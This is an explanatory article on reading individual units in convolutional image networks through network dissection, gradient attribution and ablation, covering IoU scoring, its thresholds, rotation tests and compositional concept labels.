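# Reading convolutional units with network dissection, gradient attribution and ablation, and the limits of each

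## Convolutional units and three ways of reading them

A convolutional neural network is a program used mostly for recognising images. Engineers choose its layout and supply photographs whose classes are known, and an optimisation procedure adjusts millions of numbers until the outputs mostly match those classes. The trained network often works very well, but nobody specified what any of its internal parts is for. Researchers have tried to find out afterwards, mainly with three families of methods. Network dissection matches the activity of an internal part to human concepts such as "wheel" or "grass". Gradient-based attribution identifies the pixels or internal parts to which an output is sensitive. Ablation switches parts off and measures how much worse the network performs. These methods measure different things, and much confusion comes from treating a result from one as if it were a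 result from another.

### From pixels to a class score

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. The first layer slides small blocks of weights, called filters, across this grid. At each position, the filter multiplies its weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products, plus a constant called the bias. A one-dimensional filter in CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, the notes to a Stanford course on computer vision, has the weights 1, 0 and −1. Sliding it along six pixels of brightness 9, 9, 9, 0, 0, 0 gives 0, 9, 9, 0. The filter gives zero where the brightness is constant and a large value where bright changes to dark.

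The filter's output then goes through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the function max(0, x), which replaces every negative number with zero. On the reversed row (0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9), the same filter gives 0, −9, −9, 0, which the ReLU turns into all zeros. Together, the filter and ReLU therefore respond to a fall in brightness but not to a rise.

A *unit*, or channel, is one learned filter applied at every position. The grid of values it produces for an image is its *activation map*, and the unit uses the same weights to compute every value in the grid. (Usage varies, and CS231n calls each entry of the grid a neuron.) Sharing weights this way greatly reduces the number of parameters. For example, the first layer of AlexNet applies 96 filters at 55 × 55 positions and needs 34,944 parameters, where separate weights at every position would require about 105.7 million. AlexNet is the 2012 network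 by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton that made convolutional networks the standard tool for image recognition. Sharing weights also means that a unit that reacts to a wheel in one corner of the picture will react to the same wheel nearly anywhere else, so it makes sense to ask what a unit detects without specifying a position.

Many networks then apply max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of the activation map. This shrinks the map and makes small shifts of the object matter less. The next layer repeats the procedure, but each of its filters takes all the activation maps of the layer below as input. A unit in a middle layer can thus combine several edges into a curve, and a later unit can combine curves and textures into something like a wheel.

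With each layer, a single value comes to depend on a wider patch of the original image, its *receptive field*. For a network with one path from input to output, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the width of that patch as

r₀ = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁

where kₗ is the filter width in layer l and s is the stride, the number of positions that the filter moves at each step. Two layers of width 3 and stride 1 give a receptive field of 5 pixels; if the first layer has stride 2, it is 7.

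A unit's theoretical receptive field is the largest region of the image that can influence it, but the region that strongly influences it tends to be much smaller. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured this smaller region by covering an image with an 11 × 11 pixel patch at each of about 5,000 positions and recording how much each unit's activation changed. For the last pooling layer of a network with AlexNet's layout, the theoretical receptive field was 195 pixels wide and the measured region was about 72.

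After the last convolutional layer, most of the older networks have a few fully connected layers, in which every value feeds into every output. The final one yields a single number for each class, the *class score* or logit. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(c) = exp(S(c)) / Σₖ exp(S(k))

Suppose the scores for "car", "bus" and "tractor" are 5, 3 and 1. Softmax gives "car" a probability of 0.87. If the score for "bus" drops from 3 to 1, the probability of "car" rises to 0.96, although the evidence for a car has not changed. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the raw class score to generate an image of how the network represents a single class. Anyone who reads that an image region "mattered to the output" needs to know whether that output was the score or the probability.

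### Why look inside afterwards

These explanation methods are *post-hoc*, meaning they try to explain a network's behaviour after it has been trained. The alternative is to build a model that people can follow from the start, such as a short decision tree. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, calls that approach ante-hoc.

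Post-hoc explanations are useful partly because a network can be right for a bad reason. Wang and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Measuring accuracy on similar photographs would not expose this shortcut, since the snow is there too, but examining what the classifier depends on might.

Engineers had a more practical motive. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) complained that without some understanding of why these networks work, improving them is "trial-and-error". Their pictures of AlexNet's first two layers showed filters that covered very high and very low frequencies but little in between, along with artefacts from the large stride. They therefore cut the filter width from 11 pixels to 7 and the stride from 4 to 2. The top-5 error, which is the share of images whose true class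 is missing from the network's five best guesses, fell from 18.2% to 16.5%. This is decent evidence that looking at units can be useful, though a designer could have found the same change by trying several filter sizes.

### Response, sensitivity and removal

Suppose a unit in a late layer seems to be related to wheels. We can try to find out at least three things about it.

One way to read a convolutional unit is to ask what it responds to. A researcher runs many images through the network and looks for a concept that is present where the unit's activation map is high. Network dissection does this by scoring how far the unit's active region overlaps the region that a concept covers. The result is a correlation between the unit's activity and image content. The score doesn't depend on anything downstream of the unit, so the unit's match with "wheel" would be just as good if later layers multiplied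 its output by zero.

Gradient-based attribution starts from sensitivity, which is how fast the score for a class such as "car" would change if one pixel, or one unit's activation, changed by a tiny amount while everything else stayed fixed. This rate is a derivative computed for one image. Strictly, it describes only very small changes around that image, and it need not predict the effect of a large change.

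The last method, ablation, intervenes on the network to test what happens when a unit is removed. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) set a unit's output to zero, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and measure the accuracy again without retraining. They wanted to know whether a unit that activates on trees has a causal role or only a spurious correlation with trees, which can't be determined by observing the unit alone.

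The three methods can give very different answers, as a car on the motorway illustrates. The needle of the fuel gauge follows the fuel level closely, so by the standard of correlation it is an excellent fuel detector, but the car drives on as before if the gauge's wire is cut. When the tank is half full, a spoonful more or less of fuel makes no noticeable difference to the speed, so the derivative of speed with respect to fuel is practically zero. Yet the car stops if the tank is drained.

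The same thing can happen between units. Let a and b be the activations of two units that both detect wheels, each equal to 1 when there is a wheel in the picture and 0 when there is none, and let the output, a score for "car", be

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

| a | b | 1 − a − b | after the ReLU | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

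Either unit alone is enough for the full score, so the score falls only when both are lost. The design comes from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which uses two plain inputs instead of the wheel units. Because the formula is known, anyone can check a method's results for a and b against it. This check isn't possible in a real network with hundreds of units in a layer.

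### The first pictures of units

The earliest methods produced images that a person had to interpret. In 2009 Dumitru Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal started from an arbitrary input and changed it step by step to raise the activation of a chosen unit, producing a picture of what activates the unit most. Zeiler and Fergus objected that this method needs a carefully chosen starting point and doesn't show how much the input can vary before the unit stops responding.

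Zeiler and Fergus's method, the deconvolutional network, starts from real photographs. It runs an image forward, picks one strong activation and sets all the others in that layer to zero. It then works back down through the layers. At each one it undoes any pooling by returning each value to the position of the original maximum, which must be recorded during the forward pass, then applies a ReLU and filters with the same weights flipped. The result is a pattern of pixels that resembles a fragment of the photograph, with the parts that drove the activation standing out. Zeiler and Fergus did this for the nine strongest activations of each unit they displayed. In the second layer they found corners and combinations of edge and colour; in the third, textures such as mesh; in the fourth, dog faces and birds' legs; in the fifth, whole objects such as keyboards. The photographs that most strongly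 activated one fifth-layer unit seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions highlighted the grass in the background.

The nine images that activate a unit most strongly are a narrow sample. They don't show what the unit does at middling activations, which may be the most common.

In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square over test photographs and tracked both the probability of the correct class and the activity of the fifth-layer unit that responded most strongly to the picture. In a photograph of a dog, covering the face lowered both. In a photograph of a car, the strongest unit responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classification suffered most when the square covered the wheel. In a third photograph, the strongest unit responded to people's faces, but the classification depended on the dog. The strongest unit was therefore a poor guide to the network's decision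 in the last two photographs, which Zeiler and Fergus attributed to the classifier's use of many units together.

A month later Simonyan and colleagues published the gradient version. They computed the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel, took the largest absolute value over the three colour channels, and displayed the result as a saliency map. Computing the map takes only one backward pass through the network, the same operation used in training. The map tended to fall on the object, and the team tested this by entering the method in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where the task is to draw a box around the object. The error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which is respectable for a network trained without boxes. However, the result depended partly on a colour-based segmentation step, used because the map alone might cover only the most distinctive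 part of an object.

Simonyan and colleagues also showed that the deconvolutional network computes almost the same thing as a gradient, differing only in how it treats the ReLU. The two methods therefore share nearly all of their arithmetic, though one seemed to be about what excites a unit and the other about what changes a class score.

The work that led most directly to network dissection came from Zhou and colleagues. They trained a network with AlexNet's layout on 2.4 million photographs from 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, without labelling the objects in them. They showed crowd workers the 60 image regions that most strongly activated a given unit, and asked them to name the common theme, strike out the regions that did not fit, and say whether the theme was a colour, a texture, a surface, a part, an object or a scene. In each layer, around 60% of the units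 had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their regions. Of the 256 units in the last pooling layer, 141 appeared to detect objects. Fifteen of these detected buildings, nine detected people, and six detected lamps, each a different type of lamp. Zhou and colleagues left open whether the other 115 detected textures or parts or had not finished learning.

Across object classes, the number of units detecting an object correlated at 0.54 with how common the object was in a set of annotated scenes, and at 0.84 with how often it was the most informative object for telling one kind of scene from the rest. This suggests that training produces detectors for objects that help with the task. In a separate experiment, the team took correctly classified photographs and repeatedly removed the segment whose removal lowered the class score least, until the network got the scene wrong. In bedrooms,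 the bed was among the things left at the end in 87% of cases. Both results make it plausible that the network classifies scenes through its object units, but neither involved changing a unit and measuring the effect. The correlation concerns whole groups of units, and the removal experiment changed only the photographs.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced crowd workers, who are slow and do not always agree, with an automatic score. The paper applied this score to AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet (the first of the Inception networks) and ResNet-152. Most of the evidence about individual units, across all three families of methods, comes from these four lines of models, which date from 2012 to 2015. A signal has only one route from the image to the output in AlexNet and VGG, but several in Inception and ResNet. Newer designs, especially the transformer, have since replaced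 convolutional networks in part of computer vision.

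## How Network Dissection labels a unit

Network dissection treats a unit as a crude program for outlining things in photographs, and compares its outlines with ones people have drawn and named. Bau and colleagues (2017) compared every unit in a layer with every concept in a large vocabulary. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer journal version, added more networks and checks. The procedure needs only forward passes through the network, with no gradients or further training.

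### The vocabulary

The comparison requires images in which people have already marked where each concept appears. Bau and colleagues assembled a probing dataset of such images, called Broden ("broadly and densely labeled"), from five existing collections. It contains over 60,000 images, according to *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018), a study of how units represent concepts in combination. Its labels cover 1,197 concepts of six kinds.

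| Kind of concept | Concepts | Average number of images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

(The rows add up to 1,376, presumably because some words count under more than one kind.)

Labels for objects, parts and materials apply to individual pixels, while scene and texture labels cover the whole image. A program gives every pixel one of eleven common colour names. Labels can overlap, so a pixel on the leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Network Dissection merged synonyms, ignored positional words such as "left", removed 29 overly general terms (such as "machine" for a car), and kept only concepts with at least ten examples.

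Network Dissection can only give a unit a label from this vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as an example of something a unit might detect but the method would not identify. A unit specialised in the legs of wooden chairs would get a low score for "chair". Later methods loosen this restriction by using logical combinations of concepts or free text as labels.

### From activation map to label

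Take a unit k. The first step is to run every Broden image x through the network and store the unit's activation map, Aₖ(x). The second is to find the unit's threshold Tₖ, the value that its activation exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in all images:

P(aₖ > Tₖ) = 0.005

Each unit has its own threshold, so having generally large activations does not give a unit an advantage. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a map has 14 × 14 = 196 positions, so about one position per image is active on average. The active positions may be spread unevenly, so a unit can be inactive on hundreds of photographs and then active across half of the next one.

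The activation map is much coarser than the photograph, so the third step enlarges it to the size of the annotations. Each original value is placed at the centre of its receptive field, and bilinear interpolation fills in the values between them as weighted averages of their neighbours. The binary mask Mₖ(x) marks the pixels where the enlarged map is at least Tₖ.

Let L_c(x) be the mask of the pixels annotated with concept c. The fourth step scores the unit against the concept:

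IoU(k, c) = Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The vertical bars count pixels. The numerator adds up the pixels in both masks, and the denominator adds up those in at least one. The method sums over the whole dataset before dividing, so it gives a single score rather than an average of per-image scores, and images with large marked areas count for more. The sums include only images that have at least one label of the same kind as c. Otherwise, a dog unit's score would fall when it responded to a dog in an image from the texture collection, where nobody labeled objects.

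Finally, the method labels the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, provided that this IoU exceeds 0.04. Several concepts may exceed this threshold, but the method keeps only the best one, even if the unit is polysemantic. To summarise a layer, Bau and colleagues count its *unique detectors*, the number of different concepts that label at least one unit, so ten units labelled "dog" add only one to the count.

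### What an IoU of 0.04 requires

Suppose a unit's mask covers 500 pixels over the whole dataset, the concept "wheel" covers 800, and 100 pixels belong to both. The union is 500 + 800 − 100 = 1,200 pixels, so the IoU is 100/1,200 = 0.083. This is about twice the required score, so Network Dissection labels the unit a wheel detector, even though only 20% of the unit's active area lies on wheels and its mask covers only an eighth of the wheel area.

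The best-known examples do better than this, but are still far from matching their concepts exactly. Among the units that Bau and colleagues show on their project page, all from networks trained to recognise scenes, a train unit in ResNet-152 scores 0.293, a dog unit in GoogLeNet scores 0.203, and the better of the two house units shown for VGG-16 scores 0.070. A unit can score low even if it is active only on the right things. For example, a unit active only on dogs' noses would have a low IoU with "dog" because it would miss the rest of the dog.

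The fixed activation threshold has a further consequence, which follows from the definition. Suppose that a concept covers a fraction q of the pixels, with q above 0.005, and that the unit is active on 0.005 of them. The overlap can be at most 0.005 and the union must be at least q, so

IoU ≤ 0.005 / q

This limit exceeds 0.04 only when q is below 0.125, so a concept that covers more than an eighth of the pixels can't label a unit, however well the two match. When q is below 0.005, the limit is q/0.005, so a concept that covers less than 0.02% of the pixels can't label a unit either. Both results assume that the unit fires as often on the scored images as on the dataset as a whole, which may be false for, say, a texture unit scored on close-ups of textures.

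We can also calculate what a unit would score by chance. If its active pixels fell independently of the concept, the expected overlap would be 0.005q, and the IoU would be about

0.005q / (0.005 + q − 0.005q)

For q = 0.01 this is 0.003. The table gives both quantities for several concept sizes, along with the share of the unit's active area that must lie on the concept for the IoU to reach 0.04.

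| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | IoU by chance | Share of active area needed for 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.0008 | 4.6% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.0025 | 7.7% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.0033 | 11.5% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.0046 | 42% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 0.0048 | 100% |
| 20% | 0.025 | 0.0049 | impossible |

The same cut-off is therefore lenient for small concepts and harsh for large ones. A detector of a concept that covers 1% of the pixels can pass with almost nine tenths of its active area outside that concept. The expected chance score never exceeds 0.005, so any unit that passes scores at least eight times that level. This makes a chance match less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the method scores each unit against 1,197 concepts and reports the best match. Chance matches are most likely for concepts with only a few dozen images.

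Colours show the effect at the other end. Every pixel has one of eleven colour names, so a colour covers 9% of the pixels on average, and the limit for a colour of that size is only 0.055. A colour that covers more than one pixel in eight cannot become a unit's label. This fits the results Zhou and colleagues got when they varied the activation threshold from 0.25% of positions to 4%. With looser thresholds, more units received general labels such as colours and textures. In their examples, a unit selective for paintings and another selective for horses both become "brown" detectors when the threshold is loose. The team prefers the tight threshold because it brings out what distinguishes such units, which is sensible if you want specific labels. But the label then describes only a unit's very strongest responses, and the same unit can legitimately have a different label at a different threshold.

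The 0.04 cut-off is also a convention. According to Bau and colleagues, changing it alters the number of detectors in every network but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. Researchers still use 0.04. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) applies dissection with this cut-off to 512 learned combinations of units in ResNet18 and counts 407 interpretable detectors for 269 concepts.

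### The human check

Bau and colleagues tested the labels on AlexNet trained on Places205, the scene photographs used in the 2014 study of object detectors. For each unit, crowd workers saw 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and answered yes or no to whether a given phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases were labels from network dissection, and others were descriptions that people had written for the same units in the 2014 study. The workers didn't know which were which.

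| Layer | Units in the comparison | Human descriptions judged descriptive | Dissection labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The labels are reasonably good in the fifth (and last) convolutional layer and poor in the first. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor first-layer labels to the vocabulary, since Broden's colours and textures suit only a minority of those units. Some of the disagreements between the algorithm and people look like two descriptions of the same pattern. For example, the algorithm labels one fourth-layer unit "crosswalk", while people call it "horizontal lines".

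The journal version splits the results by type of concept. In conv5, workers accepted 75% of the dissection labels for units that people had described as objects, compared with 90% of the human descriptions. For texture units, the figures were 39% and 96%. For scene units, workers accepted more of the dissection labels (86%) than of the human descriptions (81%), but there were only 21 such units. The overall figure of 71% therefore depends heavily on the 114 object units, and texture labels in a late layer are likely to be wrong more often than right.

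These figures may be optimistic for two reasons. The comparison left out units for which people had not found a valid description, about a quarter of those in conv5. And the workers saw only each unit's strongest responses, so a label could pass the check even if it fit the rest of the unit's activity badly.

### Rotating the units

Even if the labels are good, single units may not be the right things to label. A layer with 256 units produces 256 numbers at each position, which we can treat as a point in a 256-dimensional space with one axis per unit. The space also has infinitely many other directions, each a weighted mixture of units, and the definition of network dissection applies to them equally well. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that random mixtures of high-level units were as interpretable as the units themselves. If so, a label such as "lamp" on unit 13 would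 tell us little about how the network divides its computation among units, because we would have found a nameable concept in any direction we tested.

Bau and colleagues tested this with a random rotation, which replaces all the axes by new ones at right angles to each other. A case with two units gives the idea. Let a be the activation of a wheel unit and b that of a grass unit, and rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

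u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (b − a)/√2

The new coordinate u is high for wheels and also for grass, so it is a worse detector of either. No information is lost, since a = (u − v)/√2 and b = (u + v)/√2. With 256 units, each new coordinate mixes all 256 old ones.

The team rotated the output of conv5 in the Places205 network and dissected the 256 new coordinates as though they were units. They found 80% fewer unique detectors. With smaller rotations, the count fell gradually as the angle grew. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on Places365 (365 kinds of scene) and the other on ImageNet (1.2 million photographs in 1,000 object classes). The number of detectors dropped in both.

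The rotated layer has exactly the same discriminative power as the original, because a network that undoes the rotation before applying the original later layers gives identical outputs. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether later layers can learn from the rotated activations. They froze a Places365 network up to the pooling layer after conv5 and retrained the fully connected layers from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9% without rotation and 51.7% with it.

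The experiment is good evidence against the claim that any direction is as interpretable as any other, at least when we measure interpretability by overlap with Broden. It also shows that a network can classify well without units that have nameable meanings. It is much weaker support for reading any particular unit. The 80% is a total for a layer, so many individual units could still have bad labels, and random mixtures are a weak baseline. Because the accuracy is equal by construction, the experiment also can't show whether the network uses a unit as its label suggests.

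Single units match concepts better than random directions do, but they are probably not the best directions available, because well-chosen combinations of units often do better. For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi learned a weighted combination of all the thresholded units in a layer of AlexNet. On held-out images, the combination outlined the concept at least as well as the best single unit for 75.7% of concepts in conv5 and 91.6% in conv1. Many of the exceptions were concepts with few examples or very small objects, for which the learning was unreliable. The average score for objects stopped improving at around 16 units. When they computed IoU separately for each image, the best single unit scored zero on many images that contained the concept, often because none of its activations reached the threshold. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs distributed representations*,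 similarly conclude that representations spread over several units are a better basis for interpretation than single neurons.

One plausible reason the axes are special is that the ReLU acts on each unit separately and so treats the axes differently from other directions. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) develops this idea into the hypothesis that the most interpretable units are those that are active while others are silent. It finds a significant negative correlation between a unit's tendency to be active together with the rest and its interpretability score.

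*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) shows that the axes matter to the computation as well as to the labels. Brown and colleagues rotated the layers of a small convolutional network one after another, froze each rotated layer and retrained the layers above it. Accuracy fell by about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained. Zhou and colleagues got a different result because they rotated after the ReLU, just before a fully connected layer whose weights can absorb the rotation. Brown and colleagues rotated before the ReLU, which then set a different collection of values to zero, and the later layers couldn't recover the lost information.

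Yet training doesn't lead to one particular set of axes. Brown and colleagues matched units as closely as possible between pairs of networks trained from different random starting weights. The matched units didn't become more alike as the networks got wider, and except in the narrowest networks, they were less alike than matched units from two untrained networks. Bau and colleagues had found that AlexNets retrained from different starting weights end up with similar numbers of detectors. The two findings are compatible because networks can have similar numbers of detectors without having the same ones.

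### Layers, architectures and training tasks

Bau and colleagues could compare networks because they used the same score for all of them. In AlexNet, colours and textures dominate the labels in the first two layers, and more objects and parts appear in conv5. This agrees with the earlier pictures of units, but the evidence here is a count over all units rather than a selection of striking examples.

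ResNet has the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet (in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones), VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This order partly reflects size, because a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. When they divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG came first. But layer size doesn't seem to fully explain the number of unique detectors. Tripling the units in AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 (and removing its fully connected layers) produced many more unique detectors at nearly the same accuracy, but increasing them further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few.

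Networks trained on scenes have more unique detectors than those trained on ImageNet. Bau and colleagues suggest that detecting objects helps a network recognise scenes, because a scene consists of many objects. Broden may also favour scene networks, since much of its data comes from a collection of annotated scenes.

Self-supervised networks learn from tasks whose answers come from the data rather than from human labels, such as restoring the colours of a photograph, reassembling a jigsaw of it, or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks have many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. Some of the differences between them fit their training tasks. The colouring network, which receives only colourless images, has almost no colour detectors. The sound network has some detectors for things that make a noise, such as people and cars. By contrast, a network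 that Zhou and colleagues trained to caption photographs developed many object detectors.

Training details also affect which detectors appear. Removing dropout, a technique that randomly switches off values during training, produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations, raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but significantly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues guess that rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training, but they didn't test this.

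Labels can also change as training continues. Object and part detectors began to appear in the Places205 network after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each. Two units that ended up detecting cars and airplanes first detected roads. After a network trained on ImageNet was trained further on Places365, 139 of its 256 conv5 units kept their concepts. One of the others switched from white dogs to waterfalls. Of the 117 that changed, 109 moved to a concept that resembled the old one in shape, texture, colour or type of object, which suggests that training reuses a visual pattern even when the unit's label changes.

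To test whether networks with more object detectors have more useful features, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the activations of each network's last convolutional layer, using new image collections. Accuracy rose with the number of unique object detectors. But the supervised and self-supervised networks form two separate clusters, so much of the relationship may be the gap between those two groups. On some collections of object photographs, the best features came from the ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, which has fewer object detectors than the one trained on scenes.

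They then used the labels to explain individual predictions of such a classifier. Its score for a class is a weighted sum, s = Σₙ wₙxₙ, where xₙ is the total activation of unit n, so each unit contributes exactly wₙxₙ. For a photograph classified as "fishing", the units with the largest contributions were labeled person, tree, river and water. In another case, the classifier mistook gardening for cutting vegetables, and one of the top contributing units had wrongly marked the ground as a table. The arithmetic is sound for a linear classifier, but the explanations are only as reliable as the labels.

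### The 2020 version

In 2020 Bau and colleagues replaced Broden's hand-drawn outlines with a segmentation model, a separate network that predicts which pixels belong to which concept. Researchers can then dissect a network on any images, annotated or not. The vocabulary grew to 1,825 concepts, mostly object parts, partly because the team added the top, bottom, left and right halves of each object class. It no longer includes scenes or textures. The team also doubled the active area, from the top 0.5% of positions to the top 1%. The highest possible IoU for a large concept that covers a fraction q of the pixels is now 0.01/q, so a concept can cover up to a quarter of the pixels and still pass the 0.04 IoU cutoff. Because of these changes, counts from the two versions are not comparable.

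A unit's score measures its agreement with the segmentation model's predictions, which are sometimes wrong. Measured against human annotation, the model's mean IoU is 23.4% on objects, 28.8% on parts and 54.2% on materials. A low score can therefore come from a poor match between the unit and the concept or from segmentation errors.

The main test case was a VGG-16 trained on Places365 and dissected on photographs held out from training. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer, conv5_3, matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, conv5_1 matched 28 object classes, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. The number of object classes thus peaked in the last convolutional layer, and the number of parts peaked slightly earlier.

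One of these units, number 150, matches airplanes with an IoU of 9.0%, although no training class is called "airplane". The nearest classes are scenes such as "airfield", "hangar" and "runway", and photographs of them don't always contain an aircraft. Bau and colleagues tested the unit on ImageNet, which the network had never seen, by calling an image an airplane whenever the unit's peak activation exceeded 23.4. This rule separated the two airplane classes, "airliner" and "warplane", from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplanes that the rule catches and the share of other images that it rejects, so guessing would give 50%.

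IoU penalises the unit for every airplane pixel it misses, whereas the ImageNet test needs only one strong response anywhere in the picture. The ImageNet result is impressive for a single unit that nobody trained for the task, and makes it very unlikely that the label is an accident of the probing images. But balanced accuracy gives airplanes half the weight, although they are only two of the thousand classes. Suppose every class has equally many images, and the unit responds above the threshold to 85.6% of airplane images and to 14.4% of the others. For every 1.7 airplane images above the threshold, about 144 other images would also exceed it, so nearly 99% of the images that activate the "airplane unit" this strongly would show something else.

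Bau and colleagues also dissected a generative adversarial network, which turns random numbers into realistic pictures, in this case of kitchens. They compared each unit's activity with the objects in the picture the network produced. The layer with the most matches, in the middle of the network, had 19 units for objects, 41 for parts, one for a material and six for colours. One unit for parts of windows predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the picture would contain a large window. However, large windows often appeared when this unit was not active, so other units can probably produce them too.

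## Labels made of several concepts or of free text

Network dissection assigns the label "bullring" to unit 106 in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, with an IoU of 0.05. The unit also responds to baseball fields, volleyball courts and tennis courts, but the method can return only one concept from its list. Some later methods combine several concepts from the list into a formula, and others describe the unit in free text without using a list.

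### Formulas of concepts

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the unit's mask, the 0.5% threshold and the IoU, and changed only the labels, which are logical formulas of concepts. Each formula has its own mask. "Water OR river" covers the pixels annotated with either concept, AND keeps the pixels annotated with both, and NOT excludes a concept's pixels.

There are too many formulas to score them all, so Mu and Andreas used a beam search. It scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then joins each of these to every other concept with each operator, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas reach a maximum length.

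One of their formulas, for unit 483, is "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". To see how the search could arrive at it, suppose the unit is active on 200 pixels (the pixel counts in this example are invented).

| Formula | Pixels covered | Overlap with the unit | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 300 | 90 | 410 | 0.22 |
| water OR river | 400 | 140 | 460 | 0.30 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 220 | 130 | 290 | 0.45 |

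The last step loses 10 pixels of overlap but gets rid of 170 pixels on which the unit is inactive.

Mu and Andreas applied the search to the 512 units of the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten, and longer formulas added little. The IoU of unit 106 rose from 0.05 with one concept to 0.12 with three and 0.17 with ten. That unit's longest formula lists eight kinds of sports ground and excludes football fields and railings.

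They then read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 69% described a meaningful combination and that the other 31% of the units were polysemantic. Some of the meaningful formulas make no sense from the words alone. One unit's formula is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and someone has to look at the images to find that these things share vertical rails, for which the vocabulary has no label.

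### Using the formulas to mislead the network

The probed layer feeds directly into the class scores, so the weight between a unit and a class measures how strongly the unit supports that class. Mu and Andreas looked for units with a large weight whose formula contained a concept that didn't belong to the class, then edited a photograph based on that formula.

One unit that supports "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room". Another unit supports "swimming hole" and responds to water that isn't blue. Colouring the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto".

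These edits are better evidence than a high IoU because the formula correctly predicted a change in the output. But they are a few handmade examples, and some stop working when the pasted object is small. They also don't isolate the unit, since the blue water caused other networks trained on the same scenes, such as AlexNet and DenseNet-161, to misclassify the image too, and those networks don't contain that unit. Mu and Andreas attribute this to a bias in the training photographs. The igloo edit didn't transfer to other networks, so it may depend on something particular to the ResNet-18.

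### Why longer formulas score higher

A formula of up to ten concepts can always be a single concept, so the best possible score can't fall as the limit on length rises. It is also surprisingly easy to increase. Let N be the number of pixels on which the unit is active, I the number of those that the formula covers, and E the number of pixels that the formula covers outside the unit's mask. Then

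IoU = I / (N + E)

When OR adds a concept that doesn't overlap with the formula, the IoU changes from I/(N + E) to (I + i)/(N + E + e), where i is the number of the concept's pixels inside the unit's mask and e is the number outside. This raises the score whenever i/e is greater than the old IoU. If the old IoU is 0.06, any concept with more than about 5.7% of its area inside the mask raises the score. The search can therefore keep adding concepts that lie mostly outside the mask.

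La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, compared one-concept and three-concept labels on several measures. With three concepts, the mean IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.08, but the share of a unit's active area that the label covers rose only from 14% to 15%. Among images containing the label, the share in which the unit is active on the labelled region fell from 58% to 53%. They also measured how similar a unit's activations were to those on the full image when they hid everything except the labelled region, and this similarity was 0.62 with one concept and 0.57 with three. These differences are small next to the variation between units, so I wouldn't read them as a decline, but they don't support the improvement that the IoU alone would suggest.

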